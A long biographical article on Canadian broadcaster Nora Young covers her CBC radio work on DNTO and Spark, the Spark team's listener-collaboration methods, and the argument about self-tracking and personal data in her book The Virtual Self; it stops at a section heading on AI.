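# Nora Young: Canadian broadcaster, author and creator of CBC Radio's Spark

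## Early CBC work and Definitely Not the Opera, 1993 to 2007

Nora Young is a Canadian broadcaster and writer, best known for her radio work on technology and the people who use it. From 1994 to 2002 she was the first host of Definitely Not the Opera (DNTO), a Saturday afternoon radio programme on popular culture. She later created Spark, a national programme and podcast on technology and society, which she hosted from 2007 to 2024. In 2012 she published The Virtual Self, a book about why people record their own lives as data. After Spark ended she worked as a technology reporter until she retired in August 2026. On her website, *Nora Young*, she says she is motivated by digging into technology's social effects, particularly how changes in technology and design shape people's understanding of themselves.

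Most of this work was for the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC), Canada's national public broadcaster. CBC has two English-language radio networks. CBC Radio One carries news and talk, and its sister network, called CBC Stereo in the early 1990s and later CBC Radio Two, has long focused on music. A CBC executive told Watson (2016), in *Why Definitely Not the Opera is signing off CBC Radio after 22 years*, that the two networks together reached about 7 million Canadians a week in the fall of 2015.

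Young grew up in Toronto and earned a BA from the University of Toronto in 1986, then an MA in political science from McGill University in Montreal. She came to technology through politics and economics, with no background in computing. In a 2001 profile for the University of Toronto's alumni magazine, Margaret Webb traced Young's interest to a political economy course in which she studied how computers were affecting the economy. "It was like a light going on," Young told her. By then she had started in journalism as theatre critic for a student paper called The Newspaper. Her first years at CBC drew more on that experience than on her studies in political economy.

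### From Brand X to DNTO

Young first worked for CBC Radio as a freelance commentator on Brand X, a Saturday afternoon programme that premiered on June 26, 1993. André LaRivière and Bill Smith created it for Generation X, then roughly in their twenties. It took the time slot of Canada Live, a short-lived successor to Jack Farr's The Radio Show, and took over coverage of youth and pop culture from Prime Time, which CBC had just cancelled.

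Brand X, an afternoon show, had no host, and regular contributors supplied its items. The Born Freelancer, a pseudonymous columnist on freelance work who later sold at least one item to DNTO, remembers the show in *The Born Freelancer Says Goodbye to DNTO* (2016) as "a curious experiment in host-less programming" that relied almost entirely on freelancers.

For a commentator of Young's age, freelancing was a more realistic way into the media than a staff job. In the summer of Brand X's launch, the journalist Naomi Klein, then 23, complained in This Magazine that hiring freezes at newspaper chains and at CBC were shutting young people out. Dimetre Alexiou's article *Too Old*, in the Ryerson Review of Journalism (1995), reported that people under 30 made up an average of nine per cent of staff at 14 major Canadian dailies in the fall of 1994, while Canadians in their twenties were 16 per cent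 of the population. Evan Solomon, who edited Shift, a Toronto magazine about new technologies and the media, made a complaint closer to Young's later subject, telling Alexiou that newspapers had no continuing coverage of the information age and were struggling to catch up. He was talking about print, but a young freelancer interested in computers and culture had few competitors.

Brand X lasted one season. Smith then rebuilt it, and it returned in September 1994 as Definitely Not the Opera, with Young as host. She was about 30 and moved to Winnipeg, where CBC made the show.

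The name *Definitely Not the Opera* is a joke about scheduling. The show aired on CBC's other English radio network at the same time as *Saturday Afternoon at the Opera*, which had been running on CBC Stereo since April 1982. broadcasting-history.ca's *Saturday Afternoon at the Opera* describes a complete performance each week, usually from the Metropolitan Opera in New York, with a quiz at intermission.

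DNTO was a four-hour magazine programme, with a host linking separate items. CBC aimed it at a slightly older audience than Brand X had sought. The producers did not expect most people to listen for all four hours. Kirchhoff (1995), in *Pop culture finds a Saturday niche on the airwaves*, a Globe and Mail piece from the show's fifth month, described a "rolling" format that let listeners tune in and out during the day. CBC had struggled with the timeslot, and the early ratings had persuaded it that DNTO might be the solution. Kirchhoff gave part of the credit to Young, whose cool, relaxed tone suited the show.

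By 2001 DNTO had an audience of about half a million, according to Webb. Another article in the Ryerson Review of Journalism gave 3.6 million as the record audience for all of CBC's English radio, reached one fall in the mid-1990s. DNTO's audience was about a seventh of that, which makes it a large programme by the network's standards, although the comparison is rough because the figures come from different years and probably from different ways of counting.

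### What Young covered on DNTO

The Born Freelancer compares the show in these years to a good friend's house party, where you never knew who would turn up next and, if you disliked one guest, another would be along in a few minutes. The show mixed interviews, records, reviews, comedy, commentary and short documentaries. The regulars included the commentator Rex Murphy, the comedian Mary Walsh, the broadcaster Laurie Brown and the Winnipeg filmmaker Guy Maddin. The novelist Elyse Friedman wrote comedy sketches. The Chumps Without a Net, a Toronto troupe from the improv circuit, first appeared in 1995 and had its own half-hour segment in 1996 and 1997, with parodies of Star Trek and The X-Files.

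Items could run for a few minutes or much longer, which suited freelancers with odd stories to sell, and many of them placed their first national piece on the show. The Born Freelancer also thinks CBC's top managers never quite took the show seriously, and that this protected it, since the Winnipeg producers were a long way from head office in Toronto. The column, a farewell by a fond contributor, presents that last part as a guess. Its description of how the show sounded is better supported, because it fits what Kirchhoff heard in 1995.

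*Dave* (1998), a transcript on a fan site for the Canadian sketch troupe the Kids in the Hall, covers part of the March 7, 1998 broadcast in enough detail to show how the producers put an item together. Young introduces a feature on what celebrities have on their "pop culture menu". Her guest is Dave Foley, a former member of the troupe and by then a star of the American sitcom NewsRadio. She had interviewed him a few weeks earlier, when he was in Toronto to promote his film The Wrong Guy.

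After that introduction Young is barely heard. The producers cut her questions and ran Foley's answers together over clips of whatever he was talking about. He begins with Buster Keaton, who in his view understood film better than the other silent comics and never begged for the audience's sympathy. He moves on to the Marx Brothers and to Jerry Lewis, whom he finds brilliant in segments but seldom for a whole movie. He watches South Park when he remembers which night it is on. Young interrupts only once, saying "Guilty?" in a robotic voice to get him to talk about guilty pleasures. Foley says he feels no guilt about any of it, then praises Green Acres, a 1960s sitcom about a city couple on a farm, comparing its logic to that of the absurdist playwright Ionesco. He lists some bands, several of them Canadian, and closes with a joke about living in a sealed plexiglass case in Los Angeles.

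Young returns to identify Foley, mentions the film again, and uses Los Angeles to introduce the next item, on interning in Hollywood. A song follows. Foley had come to promote a movie, but Young mentions it only twice, briefly, and the rest of the time goes to his tastes. Someone who tuned in halfway through would have missed very little, which was the purpose of the rolling format.

That item did not involve technology. Young covered the subject regularly on DNTO, but it was probably a sideline on a show about entertainment. Penguin Random House's *Nora Young*, her publisher's biography, says she "first began writing and broadcasting about technologically mediated change" on the show. A later speaker's biography from the University of Toronto says she often focused on new media and technology there. Both date from after Spark had made her known as a technology journalist, and such biographies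 tend to play up whatever led to the present job. Webb, writing while Young still hosted DNTO, describes the programme as a road trip across pop culture, with music, books and film as the main route and digital culture as the soft shoulder that Young sometimes veered onto.

When digital technology did come up, it was partly as a tool for artists without money. Young told Webb that it had made it easier for small players to put out books, CDs and films, and that she had a do-it-yourself spirit and liked to draw attention to work without a big budget. This was a common hope at the time, but her broader view of computers was less common for an enthusiast in 2001. She thought they defined the economy of the age and shaped how people related to one another. She saw tangible benefits in being able to reach people all over the world, but she also believed that technology was "making our relationships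 shallower and more use-oriented".

That is a strong claim, and she had no space to argue for it in a short profile. By "use-oriented" she seems to have meant that people were coming to treat their contacts as means to something else. This is her earliest opinion on technology with a dated source. As in many of her later questions, she starts with what a tool does to the people who have it and leaves how it works for later.

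Sook-Yin Lee, a musician and former host on the music video channel MuchMusic, replaced Young in September 2002. Under Lee, the programme gradually moved from pop culture toward documentary and personal stories. It still had its Winnipeg producers when CBC announced its end, according to iNFOnews' *CBC Radio One's 'DNTO (Definitely Not The Opera)' ending its run*. The last episode aired on May 14, 2016.

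### Freelance work and The Sniffer, 2002 to 2007

Young spent the next five years without a weekly network show. The best source for this period is her short biography in mesh conference's *mesh Panelists* (2007), published that April, when she was due to appear on a panel at the Toronto technology conference. It lists miniseries for CBC and documentaries for programmes such as Ideas. Technology had been one of many subjects on DNTO, but she now covered it as a columnist for CBC Radio and for CBC Newsworld, the broadcaster's cable news channel. She also contributed frequently to the Toronto Star.

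Ideas was nearly the opposite of a programme designed for dipping in and out, and a documentary there gave Young room to follow one question at length. It had been on the air since 1965, when CBC's listings magazine announced it as a series "for people who just enjoy thinking", a line that CBC Radio's *About The Show* still quoted around 2006. It ran for an hour, five days a week, and broadcast the Massey Lectures, an annual series by a distinguished scholar or writer. The University of Toronto biography says Young's documentaries and miniseries explore what it is to be human in a rapidly changing world. That description is too broad to show what any given programme argued, but it emphasises people, as she had in her conversation with Webb.

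By 2006 Young was also making a podcast, *The Sniffer*, with Cathi Bond, a writer who had reviewed films and culture on DNTO. They published it on the web themselves, promising "the best in trends, marketing, and the future" three times a week in episodes of about five minutes. Each host usually explained to the other one thing she had come across, often on a design or technology site. They then asked listeners a question in the show notes.

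Episode notes from around 2011, a few years after this period, illustrate the format, which nearly always pairs a gadget, usually a slightly silly one, with a question about how people would live with it. In one episode, Young describes a concept for a face mask that would charge a phone with the wearer's breath, while Bond discusses a plan to send passengers through airless tubes. The hosts admit that the mask is goofy and ask how people are going to power all the gadgets they own. In another, Young talks about a Japanese trial that let drivers order a drive-through meal from the car's navigation system, and the notes include a question about distracted driving. In a third, she discusses Little Printer, a small device that prints its owner's information on paper, and the question is whether paper lists still have a place in anyone's life.

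The podcast outlasted, or nearly outlasted, both of the radio programmes Young is known for hosting at length. Young and Bond were still making episodes in 2023, when Spotify introduced AI translation of podcasters' voices, and later told listeners they needed a little hiatus.

In 2007, though, podcasting was new, and it let Young work in both mainstream and social media. The mesh conference biography describes the relationship between the two as her "current passion", at a time when "social media" covered blogs and podcasts as well as the young social networks. The organisers wrote that she was exploring it as "an avid podcaster" and "a lazy blogger". During the week she might speak as a columnist for the national broadcaster, whose audience had little way to respond, and then release a five-minute podcast episode and ask its listeners what they thought. The biography ends by noting that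 she was developing a new series for CBC Radio, almost certainly Spark, which went on the air that September.

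## How Spark was created and made with its listeners

Spark first aired on CBC Radio One on September 5, 2007. Young had been working on a pitch and pilots, and that June she emailed Dan Misener under the subject line "that tech show". In *That tech show*, a farewell written on his last day at Spark, Misener says the pilots sounded great and that he worked on the programme for four and a half years. He and Elizabeth Bowie were the co-producers. At least one account also includes Tom Howell in the founding team. Howell presented "Techiquette", a segment on the ethics of using technology.

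CBC first advertised Spark as a guide to "the Next Big Thing", in a blurb that McGuire (2007) copied into a blog post, *Nora's Spark*, two days before the first broadcast. By the following spring, CBC's website described the show as "not just technology for gearheads" but a programme about how technology affects people's lives, which was closer to Young's interests. In *Lighting a Spark*, a March 2008 report for the Ryerson Review of Journalism, Burke describes bringing a two-year-old digital recorder to an interview with the team and expecting them to laugh at it. Bowie stared at it and said, "Oh, look at that."

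*Search Engine and Spark* (Barefoot, 2008) quotes the show's own examples of a Spark story: wikis in the workplace, the video game Guitar Hero in the living room, and the trailer park as a new trend in design. The first two are about technology in places where people work and live, while the third hardly involves technology.

### What was in an early episode

CBC Radio's *New Program Schedule* (2007) lists Spark in a half-hour slot at 11:30 on Wednesday mornings. A second broadcast followed at four on Saturday afternoons, the same afternoon as DNTO.

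One early episode dealt with how-to videos. While researching them, Young came across Common Craft, a company that makes short videos explaining technology in plain language. According to Common Craft's *Interview with Nora Young on CBC Radio's Spark*, she asked what makes a good explanation, why technology needs one, and why how-to videos were multiplying online. She then alarmed her guest by asking for an explanation of podcasting on the spot. Many people listening on an ordinary radio would not have known what a podcast was, so they could use the answer to judge whether the advice on explaining things worked.

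Other episodes had more items. Slaw's *The Friday Fillip* lists several from one episode, including a ride on the Warbike (an artist's bicycle that turns nearby wireless networks into sound), a way to boost a Wi-Fi signal with aluminum foil and a glue stick, William Kamkwamba on the windmill he built to bring electricity to his home, and Ory Okolloh on blogging in Africa. The foil and the windmill, both homemade solutions to practical problems, fit the do-it-yourself spirit that Young had claimed for herself on DNTO.

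The team also followed up with people it had interviewed. In October 2007 Young spoke to Cory Kidd, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had built a robotic weight-loss coach and was comparing it with more traditional ways of tracking weight loss. Young called him again in December, Misener (2007) wrote in *Update on Cory Kidd and his weight loss social robot*, a post on the show's blog. By then he had finished the study, defended his thesis and formed a company. Young was asking about machines that help people keep records of themselves five years before *The Virtual Self*.

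### How listeners contributed

Spark's producers asked listeners for comments before a broadcast, whereas most programmes invite them afterwards. According to Burke, a producer would post an idea or observation on the blog with a question, such as whether readers had a funny story about helping a parent with technology. The producer usually waited about a week, then sorted through the comments and sometimes contacted people who had left interesting ones. Young used this material in her interviews. The completed interview went up on the blog for further comments, and the final programme drew on all of this material. Listeners could also contribute by phone. Misener particularly liked the moment when Young cut mid-interview to a question that a listener had posted for that guest.

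Blog posts from late 2007 show how one idea went from a listener's complaint to an episode. In late November a listener named Craig Stowell complained that the show never mentioned how much energy gadgets used. He wrote that his new laptop drew about 50 per cent more than the one he had bought two years earlier. On December 4 Bowie replied that the team had heard him and was working on a story. She asked other readers whether a gadget's energy use would stop them from buying an upgrade, and she sent Stowell a reusable Spark grocery bag. Young asked for comments on air the next week. On December 18 Bowie posted links on measuring household electricity use, some of which readers had supplied. According to Misener's notes, the next day's episode included Howell asking whether it was ethical to upgrade to the latest power-hungry electronics.

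The whole process took less than a month. Stowell supplied the subject and the criticism, other listeners supplied tips, and Howell turned it into a segment with a question of its own. Most requests to listeners were lighter. Young asked people for their favourite board games and for the reminders they emailed to themselves. She also asked for their technological New Year's resolutions and offered her own, to revive her neglected personal blog.

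The less usual part of the method was posting the full interviews, which let anyone compare the recording with the edited version. Peter Rukavina, who lived with a Wi-Fi-enabled toy rabbit called a Nabaztag, recorded his interview from a CBC studio in Charlottetown while Young sat in Toronto. Spark posted the raw audio the same day, about a week before the broadcast, and he thought it would help listeners understand what happens between an interview and the polished item. The show was still posting full interviews when Rukavina (2011) returned as a guest to talk about his home energy data. By his account, that recording appeared seemingly within seconds of the end of the conversation.

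### The Collaboration Show

In early 2008 the team took this further by setting up a wiki, a website whose pages any user can edit, with software from a company called Socialtext. Listeners could propose topics, add what they knew and write questions for upcoming guests. Mathew Ingram described the plan that January in a Globe and Mail column, which Newslinet reproduced in *Qui radio wiki, il programma lo fate voi* (2008). Young told Ingram it was "a way of making public radio in a public way" and would also let people see how a radio show came together.

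The producers tested listener collaboration with an entire episode, "The Collaboration Show", planned for February 6, 2008. They posted a script online, and the episode consisted of what the audience did with it. Its subject was crowdsourcing, the practice of getting work or ideas from a large group of people online, which was also how the episode was made. Newslinet's introduction to the column names one planned guest, Axel Bruns, an Australian scholar of social media with a forthcoming book about people who produce and use material at the same time.

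Burke does not report how many people edited the script or how much they changed, so it is hard to tell whether a crowd or a few enthusiasts wrote the episode. Barefoot, who followed the show from the start, wondered that May how the producers were measuring success. The Italian introduction also raised doubts about whether listeners would tire of taking part and whether any of it was new, since phone-in programmes had been putting the public on air for at least forty years. The comparison with phone-ins is partly fair, but a caller answers a question the host has already chosen, whereas Stowell had chosen his own.

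Burke raised a more basic objection, asking whether a self-selecting group of listeners could ever prove more popular than a team of trained, reputable journalists. Steve Pratt, who directed digital programming at CBC Radio 3, answered that traditional radio still had far larger numbers and would not collapse overnight. Young replied that different audiences wanted different things. She added that working this way meant giving up some of the "know-it-all control aspect" of broadcasting and recognising that some people in the audience might know more about the subject than the host.

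That second answer works well for questions of fact, because a host who covers five subjects in half an hour will always have listeners who know one of them better. It is a weaker answer to the problem of self-selection. The people who commented on a technology programme's blog in 2007 were probably keener on gadgets than most of the Radio One audience, so their stories could show that something had happened to someone but not how common it was. Spark's producers still chose the material and Young still did the interviewing, which protected the show from the worst of this. Burke thought that pooling perspectives gave the show a more authoritative voice, but any authority depended at least as much on how the staff sorted those perspectives.

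Young also gave a practical reason. Listeners' contributions let the team do imaginative things without spending much money, which she said gave them a great deal of freedom.

### Search Engine

CBC launched a second technology programme, Search Engine, in the same month as Spark. Hosted by Jesse Brown, it aired on Thursdays at 11:30, a day after Spark aired in the same slot. Search Engine's stories included the unregulated online casinos on servers at the Kahnawake Mohawk reserve near Montreal, and a Chinese blogger whose site had been shut down 48 times.

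The two shows overlapped enough to confuse people who liked both. In Penmachine's *Spark me up* (2008), a blogger writes that he could not always remember which one had carried a given interview. He had just decided that Spark was his favourite because Young had asked him to be on it. She had heard indirectly about a talk he gave on life, death and his blog, and had contacted him through Facebook.

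Barefoot said Search Engine covered the culture and politics of the web, while Spark was less concerned with the web and took more of its material from listeners. He tired of Brown's indignation, which sometimes made Search Engine feel more like commentary than reporting. About 80 per cent of Spark's stories were new to him, while about 80 per cent of Search Engine's were already familiar, which he attributed to his own reading habits. One of his readers preferred Brown's style to Young's "slightly condescending and cutesy" asides to the audience.

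In June 2008 CBC took Search Engine off the radio. Penmachine's *Sayonara, "Search Engine"* (2008) notes that it was among the network's most-downloaded podcasts. In its last regular episode, Brown questioned the industry minister, Jim Prentice, about a new copyright bill, and Prentice did not come across well. According to Kaszor's *Solo Mission*, CBC's official reason was that it liked the stories so much that it wanted Brown to take them to programmes with wider audiences. He would keep the podcast going alone, much of it from home. Brown later told Now Toronto that the decision was purely financial. By then TVO, Ontario's public educational broadcaster, had picked up the podcast.

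Both explanations may be true, since one man at home costs less than a team and could still supply other shows. Neither explains why CBC kept Spark and not Search Engine. Perhaps a programme about everyday life suited a general network better than one about hacking and copyright, but no one from CBC said so in these accounts.

Brown told Kaszor that since the change, listeners had supplied most of his stories and almost taken over the role of his lost team. Like Young, he assumed that on any topic somebody listening knew more than he did, but he was warier about where this could lead. He thought broadcasters sounded false when they told the public that the news was now theirs to make, because people already had a platform in the internet. He wanted listeners to bring the stories and journalists to do the legwork. Spark was better placed than he was to work that way because it still had its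 producers.

### Podcasts and stations abroad

Spark had a podcast feed from the start, and Sirius satellite radio also carried the show. The team later added Spark Plus, a feed of bonus audio such as full interviews. From November 2008 to October 2011 they also ran Spark Lite, a version with smaller files for people with slow connections. It ended when its outside hosting service, blip.tv, stopped accepting MP3 files.

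Vermont Public Radio began carrying the show in January 2010. The announcement by VPR (2010) includes a staff member's account of first hearing Spark, when Young's piece on captchas caught her interest. Captchas are the distorted words that people type to prove to a website that they are human. People were spending 150,000 hours a day on them, and some researchers had found a way to use that effort to help digitize books. The Australian Broadcasting Corporation's Radio National also broadcast the show. Episodes eventually ran for 54 minutes. Spark had produced 501 episodes by late February 2021, or about 37 a year.

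### The Creative Commons dispute

Spark also lost the Creative Commons music it had used since its first season, because its podcast was so successful. Creative Commons is a non-profit organisation that writes standard licences with which musicians can let others reuse their work, on conditions the musicians choose. In Creative Commons' *FMA Guest Curator* (2010), Misener explains that while making the first episode the team kept asking what the internet sounded like, and decided that it sounded like this music, which was collaborative and open to remixing. In return, the team released audio of its own in 2009 for musicians to cut up, after an interview with Kutiman, an Israeli producer who built songs out of other people's YouTube clips. The licence allowed reuse with credit but not for commercial purposes (Creative Commons, 2009).

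In October 2010 a listener asked why a new episode had no links to Creative Commons music. Misener replied that management no longer allowed such music in CBC podcasts, and that the show now used APM Music, a commercial library CBC had already licensed. Techdirt's *CBC Stops Using Creative Commons Music* (2010) reports that CBC gave three explanations. Lily Mills, who worked on CBC Radio's podcasts, first said the music conflicted with collective agreements between CBC and certain talent agencies. She then said APM was the most cost-effective choice, because radio could share the licence CBC Television had bought. Later Chris Boyce, CBC Radio's programming director, said some podcasts were commercial because they carried advertisements or were sold as downloads on iTunes, and most Creative Commons music could not be used commercially. He denied that any outside group was behind the decision.

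Michael Geist, a law professor who writes on copyright, had publicised the ban in *CBC Bans Use of Creative Commons Music on Podcasts* (2010) and at first blamed the agencies. He found Boyce's reason much more sensible, but it did not explain a complete ban. Some musicians do allow commercial use, including at least one on a playlist Spark had put together. Creative Commons reported in *On CBC podcasts and CC-licensed music available for commercial use* (2010) that about 26 per cent of the nearly 40,000 albums on Jamendo, a music-sharing site, permitted it, or roughly 10,000 albums, although Boyce had complained of a lack of range.

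Geist proposed letting programmes use any track with the appropriate rights. That would have been legal, but someone would have had to check every clip. A pseudonymous commenter on Geist's post, who claimed to work for CBC, wrote that after the last round of layoffs cut 700 jobs, the few staff left on each production had no time to seek permissions. If that is right, the ban was meant to save labour as much as to protect copyright.

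## The Virtual Self: her argument about self-tracking and personal data

Young wrote *The Virtual Self* while hosting Spark, and the idea came partly from an early guest on the show, the New York designer Nicholas Felton. He published an annual report on his own life for each year from 2005 to 2014, mostly in charts and figures. Drąg (2024), in *Tracking Change in Data-Driven Autobiography*, notes that Felton counted 968 alcoholic drinks in 2007 and 179 miles travelled with a moustache in 2008.

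Young told Pete Nowak, an occasional contributor to Spark, that she came to see Felton as an extreme case of something that phones were making easy for everybody (*Ever wondered why we share so much information about ourselves*, Maclean's). She pitched a book about the personal habit of self-tracking. In Communitech's *When tech meets culture, sparks fly*, she said she noticed only after starting work that something similar was happening on a larger scale, as sensors and pooled records began to show how whole cities behaved. McClelland & Stewart published the book on April 10, 2012, with the subtitle *How Our Digital Lives Are Altering the World Around Us*.

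### Why people record themselves

Young begins by asking what pleasure people get from seeing daily life turned into numbers. By 2012 free online services let them log the films they watched, the routes they walked and the drinks they had. Young expected readers to dismiss the habit as one for neurotics and narcissists. Ian Kerr, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, quotes her opening in *Auto-Reportage and the Enlightened User* (2012), a review for Jotwell, an online journal where legal scholars recommend new work.

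Her reply starts with a broad definition of self-tracking. A Facebook status update counts because it records a passing mood or activity where other people can see it. She compares posting one to the tiny creatures in Dr. Seuss's *Horton Hears a Who* calling out that they are there. By this definition, most people with a social media account were tracking themselves, including many who would never have worn a pedometer.

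Young uses the term auto-reportage for "the continual registering of attitudes, tastes, and whereabouts". Kerr takes the word to combine a journalist's eyewitness report with the senses of "auto" in "autobiography" and "automatic".

Young thinks people like their data because it gives them a sense that life is not random and that small daily acts add up to a picture of who they are. She does not think narcissism explains self-tracking. Kerr connects the appeal to apophenia, the tendency to see patterns in random data. Young told Maclean's that people want a narrative, and that they now trust numbers where people in an earlier era might have kept a diary. She also said that people track things to motivate themselves or change a habit.

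Apophenia is an awkward basis for the rest of the book, because Young counts self-knowledge among the main benefits of tracking. If the pleasure of tracking comes from finding patterns in noise, someone can enjoy a graph of their moods and learn nothing true from it. Young did know that data could mislead, and she asked in both interviews how far anyone should trust it.

Young's argument that self-tracking isn't narcissistic is stronger for some of her examples than for others. Carlos Rizo, whose story appears in the student review *Using Virtual Technology to Actually Lose Weight*, began keeping records after a serious accident in 2006 left him in pain for years. He did so to learn what made the pain better or worse, not out of vanity. Status updates are harder to defend because Young herself describes them as a way of being seen by others.

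She also calls self-tracking "our gin", probably a reference to the writer Clay Shirky, who had described gin as how Londoners of the 1720s coped with the shock of city life. She seems to mean that people document their bodies and whereabouts because so much of what they do now happens on a screen.

Tracking has drawbacks even when nobody else sees the data. Young worried that running or eating a meal could become a "stats-driven" activity and stop being a pleasure. The student reviewer, who had lost 55 pounds partly by adding up calories, had given up constant monitoring after a year for much the same reason. According to Drąg, Young also thought people could track compulsively, which she linked to an American culture of relentless scheduling. "We are a culture drunk on numbers," she writes. Asked about that phrase in Edify's *Nora Young Plugged In*, she said things like quality risk "falling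 off the table" because nobody can measure them.

### Franklin's notebook

Young's main historical example is Benjamin Franklin, who set out as a young man to reach moral perfection and tracked his faults. Franklin describes the method in his *Autobiography*. He made a small book with a page for each of thirteen virtues. On every page he ruled seven columns in red ink for the days of the week and thirteen rows for the virtues. Each day he examined his conduct and marked every fault with a black spot in the matching square. He hoped the book would have no spots after thirteen weeks.

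Young thinks modern self-trackers share Benjamin Franklin's "understanding of the self as a project". Franklin could not observe his own character directly, so he counted his lapses and used the count to judge whether he was improving. Someone who logs meals or moods does something similar. Young calls this personal accountancy, and Kerr was so taken with the idea that he saw a potential for moral development in self-tracking.

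The comparison with Franklin fits deliberate trackers best. A status update has no target and no mark for failure, so it resembles an ordinary diary more than Franklin's grid. Young's wide definition of self-tracking lets her write about nearly everyone online, but only some of them share the ideal of self-improvement she takes from Franklin.

Automation is a bigger difficulty, which Young found by trying the tools herself. One service, Daytum, required her to decide what to track and then remember to enter it. She told Maclean's that she was not good with details and had trouble keeping it up. Another, RescueTime, automatically recorded how she spent her time on the computer once she had installed it. She expected most tracking to become automatic, but she also thought that something would be lost, because choosing what to record and making the effort to record it had made her more thoughtful.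 Franklin's daily examination took the same kind of effort, and that effort made it a moral exercise. An app can keep a much more complete record than he did without requiring it.

Franklin also went through his book less and less often and eventually stopped, although he always carried it with him, according to 43 Folders, a website about personal productivity. He never reached perfection but felt better for having tried. He kept the record of his lapses private until he chose to write about them, whereas the data people record about themselves today usually goes to a company.

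### Who holds the data

Young calls the resulting picture a data map, a digital double of someone's everyday life that becomes more complete as more of that life goes online. The later part of the book is about what happens when companies, governments or researchers combine these maps. Third Tuesday, a social media meetup series that hosted her in 2012, quoted her as saying that people could use the data for personal insight and to build better communities, or for "control, surveillance, and profit".

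Young took seriously the possibility that personal data could be useful to the public. Planners had long relied on census figures, which go out of date. Sandy Pentland, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was working on "dynamic demographics", using the location of cellphones to see where people were at a given moment. In another of her examples, people in Portland, Oregon, reported hearing a loud boom on Twitter in 2010. Residents rated how loud it had been, and a map of their answers pointed police to the park where a pipe bomb had gone off. She also described asthma inhalers with GPS that recorded where attacks happened. None of these projects had to publish anyone's name to be useful. She told Maclean's that a city needs to know what people are doing, but not what she in particular is doing.

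Leaving out names may not be enough, though. Researchers had already identified people in parts of some supposedly anonymous data sets. Young's concern went beyond public policy, because she thought the mathematics of keeping data anonymous was still poorly understood.

Young also worried about information moving from one setting to another. Her example was a Quebec woman on disability leave for depression, whose insurer found photographs of her smiling on a beach and questioned whether she was depressed. Young did not claim to know the facts of the case. She argued that nobody would call a beach photo indiscreet, so the usual advice not to overshare would not have helped. The woman would have had to predict that an insurance investigator would treat a holiday picture as medical evidence.

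Companies can also change the terms after people have shared something. Young discusses Facebook's shifting privacy settings and some of its past oversteps, according to another student review, Forbes's *Data Visualization*. She told Edify that Facebook and Google both wanted to be "the home for people's virtual selves". There was money in that, but she thought a company would also have to earn people's trust as the keeper of their data.

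The legal basis for most of this is the standard-form contract, which a company writes and a user can only accept in full or refuse. Most people click "agree" without reading the terms, and most courts have enforced such agreements anyway. Young wanted to rethink the contracts that people sign with online companies. Kerr, who works in this field, shared her concern that these contracts had made it much harder for people to control their own data.

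### Her remedies

Her first remedy is to choose what to measure. People often fill out social media profiles by listing products and entertainment they like, and Young asks who decided that this was the way to describe a person. She argues that people who want to learn about themselves through tracking should think harder about what a tool counts and pick another if it counts the wrong things.

She also asks readers to become "data activists", people who treat their data as their own and demand rules for its use. They could choose to pool it for public purposes, so that residents could map a neighbourhood according to what they value. She thought public debate focused too much on the relationship between individual customers and companies, and too little on what communities could do with the same information.

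Finally, according to Kerr, Young calls for new laws to limit how far companies can use standard contract terms to treat self-trackers as a mere means to corporate ends. This is the most demanding of her proposals because it requires legislation, while readers can switch apps on their own.

### Reviews

Kerr's review was the most enthusiastic. He liked that Young did not treat users as fools who had brought the harms of sharing on themselves, and he thought privacy lawyers could learn from this. He believed courts were increasingly relying on a superficial idea of online life when deciding whether someone had a reasonable expectation of privacy. He argued that people do not give up that expectation whenever they post something, and that Young had explained why. If they share to build a record of themselves, and for particular people to see, they are not consenting to every later use. The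 legal conclusion is mostly Kerr's, since a judge could accept everything Young says about motives and still rule that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in a public post.

Kerr also warned that the issues might not look entirely new to specialists in internet law. He had counted more than a dozen recent books about the self in the digital world. Hansen's (2012) review for the Literary Review of Canada, *Digital and Disembodied*, placed Young's book in the same crowded field. She described a range from Shirky, who saw the internet as a chance to put people's collaborative spirit to good use, to Jaron Lanier, who wrote *You Are Not a Gadget* and saw the internet as a threat. Young belongs somewhere between them, since she told Communitech that her view of technology was both positive and sceptical, and also neither.

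The Coast, a Halifax weekly, found the book accessible and thoughtful but "occasionally a bit meandering". Miller (2012) was much harsher in *The Virtual Self leaves us wondering*, a review in The Peak, Simon Fraser University's student newspaper. Miller, a communications student, complained of constant repetition, missing sources and terms that Young didn't properly define. She also wanted more on the consequences of tracking, but this complaint carries less weight because she stopped reading closely a little over halfway through, and Young's proposals come in the last two chapters. Her complaint about sources is fairer. Kerr also noticed the lack of footnotes, although he told academics not to be fooled by it.

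The best criticism from a professional reviewer concerned those final chapters. In *Web watchers gather more and more information about us*, a review for the Winnipeg Free Press, Stimpson (2012) liked the book but called Young's optimism "unfounded". He argued that data activists would often face very rich and powerful interests that tend to get their way, and that rules are hard to enforce on the internet. Penguin Random House later used the words "Thoughtful and engaging" from his review to advertise the book.

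### Whether individual choice is enough

Felton's later career lends some support to the objection Stimpson raised in his questions. Felton was the model of a tracker who chose what to measure. After his first six reports, Facebook hired him, and he designed its Timeline feature, which arranged a user's posts as a life story. Users could fill in their Timeline using categories they had not chosen. Young hoped people would pick their tools wisely, but that depended on their having plenty of independent tools to pick from. In 2012 she thought they did, and told Communitech that giant corporations were not necessarily driving innovation.

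Later legal writing raises two further problems. *Death of the Data Subject (2021)* describes how companies hold users to the terms they clicked on, while arguing in court that people whose faces they have scanned have no standing to sue. Reading a contract carefully does little good if it binds only one side. In Strickler's interview *Legal scholar Salome Viljoen on using data to create the positive conditions*, the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen argues that much of the value of one person's data lies in what it reveals about other people. Someone who refuses every app can therefore still be predictable from the records of those who accepted.

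Young accepts much of this. In a statement printed by St. Benedict's Table, a Winnipeg church, when she was due to speak at its 2022 conference, she says that data is personal but also social, because people do not live as "isolated atoms". She says the answers on regulation will lie with lawyers, governments and privacy scholars, "but we also need to step up". She had already asked for new laws on contracts in her book, so this was not a new position. Her support for new laws answers the charge that she left everything to individual choice, but not Stimpson's doubt that the activists could win. She had told Maclean's that she did not claim to know the answers.

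Her emphasis had shifted by March 2017, when she gave a keynote at a workshop in Hamilton, Ontario. The abstract, in McMaster University's *The Computable Self and the Politics of Data* (2017), lists unacknowledged bias and the targeting of vulnerable groups among the risks, and describes data as already affecting people's credit ratings and the jobs employers would consider them for. She asked her audience to be "active digital citizens". A lender can look up a person's credit rating whether or not that person has ever tracked anything, so choosing a better app would not help much with that problem.

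## AI on Spark, the end of the show and her later work

In *The Virtual Self*, Young asked what companies would do with the data people record about their lives. By Spark's last season, companies had begun using almost anything people put online to train generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video on request.

### "Hitting the AI wall"

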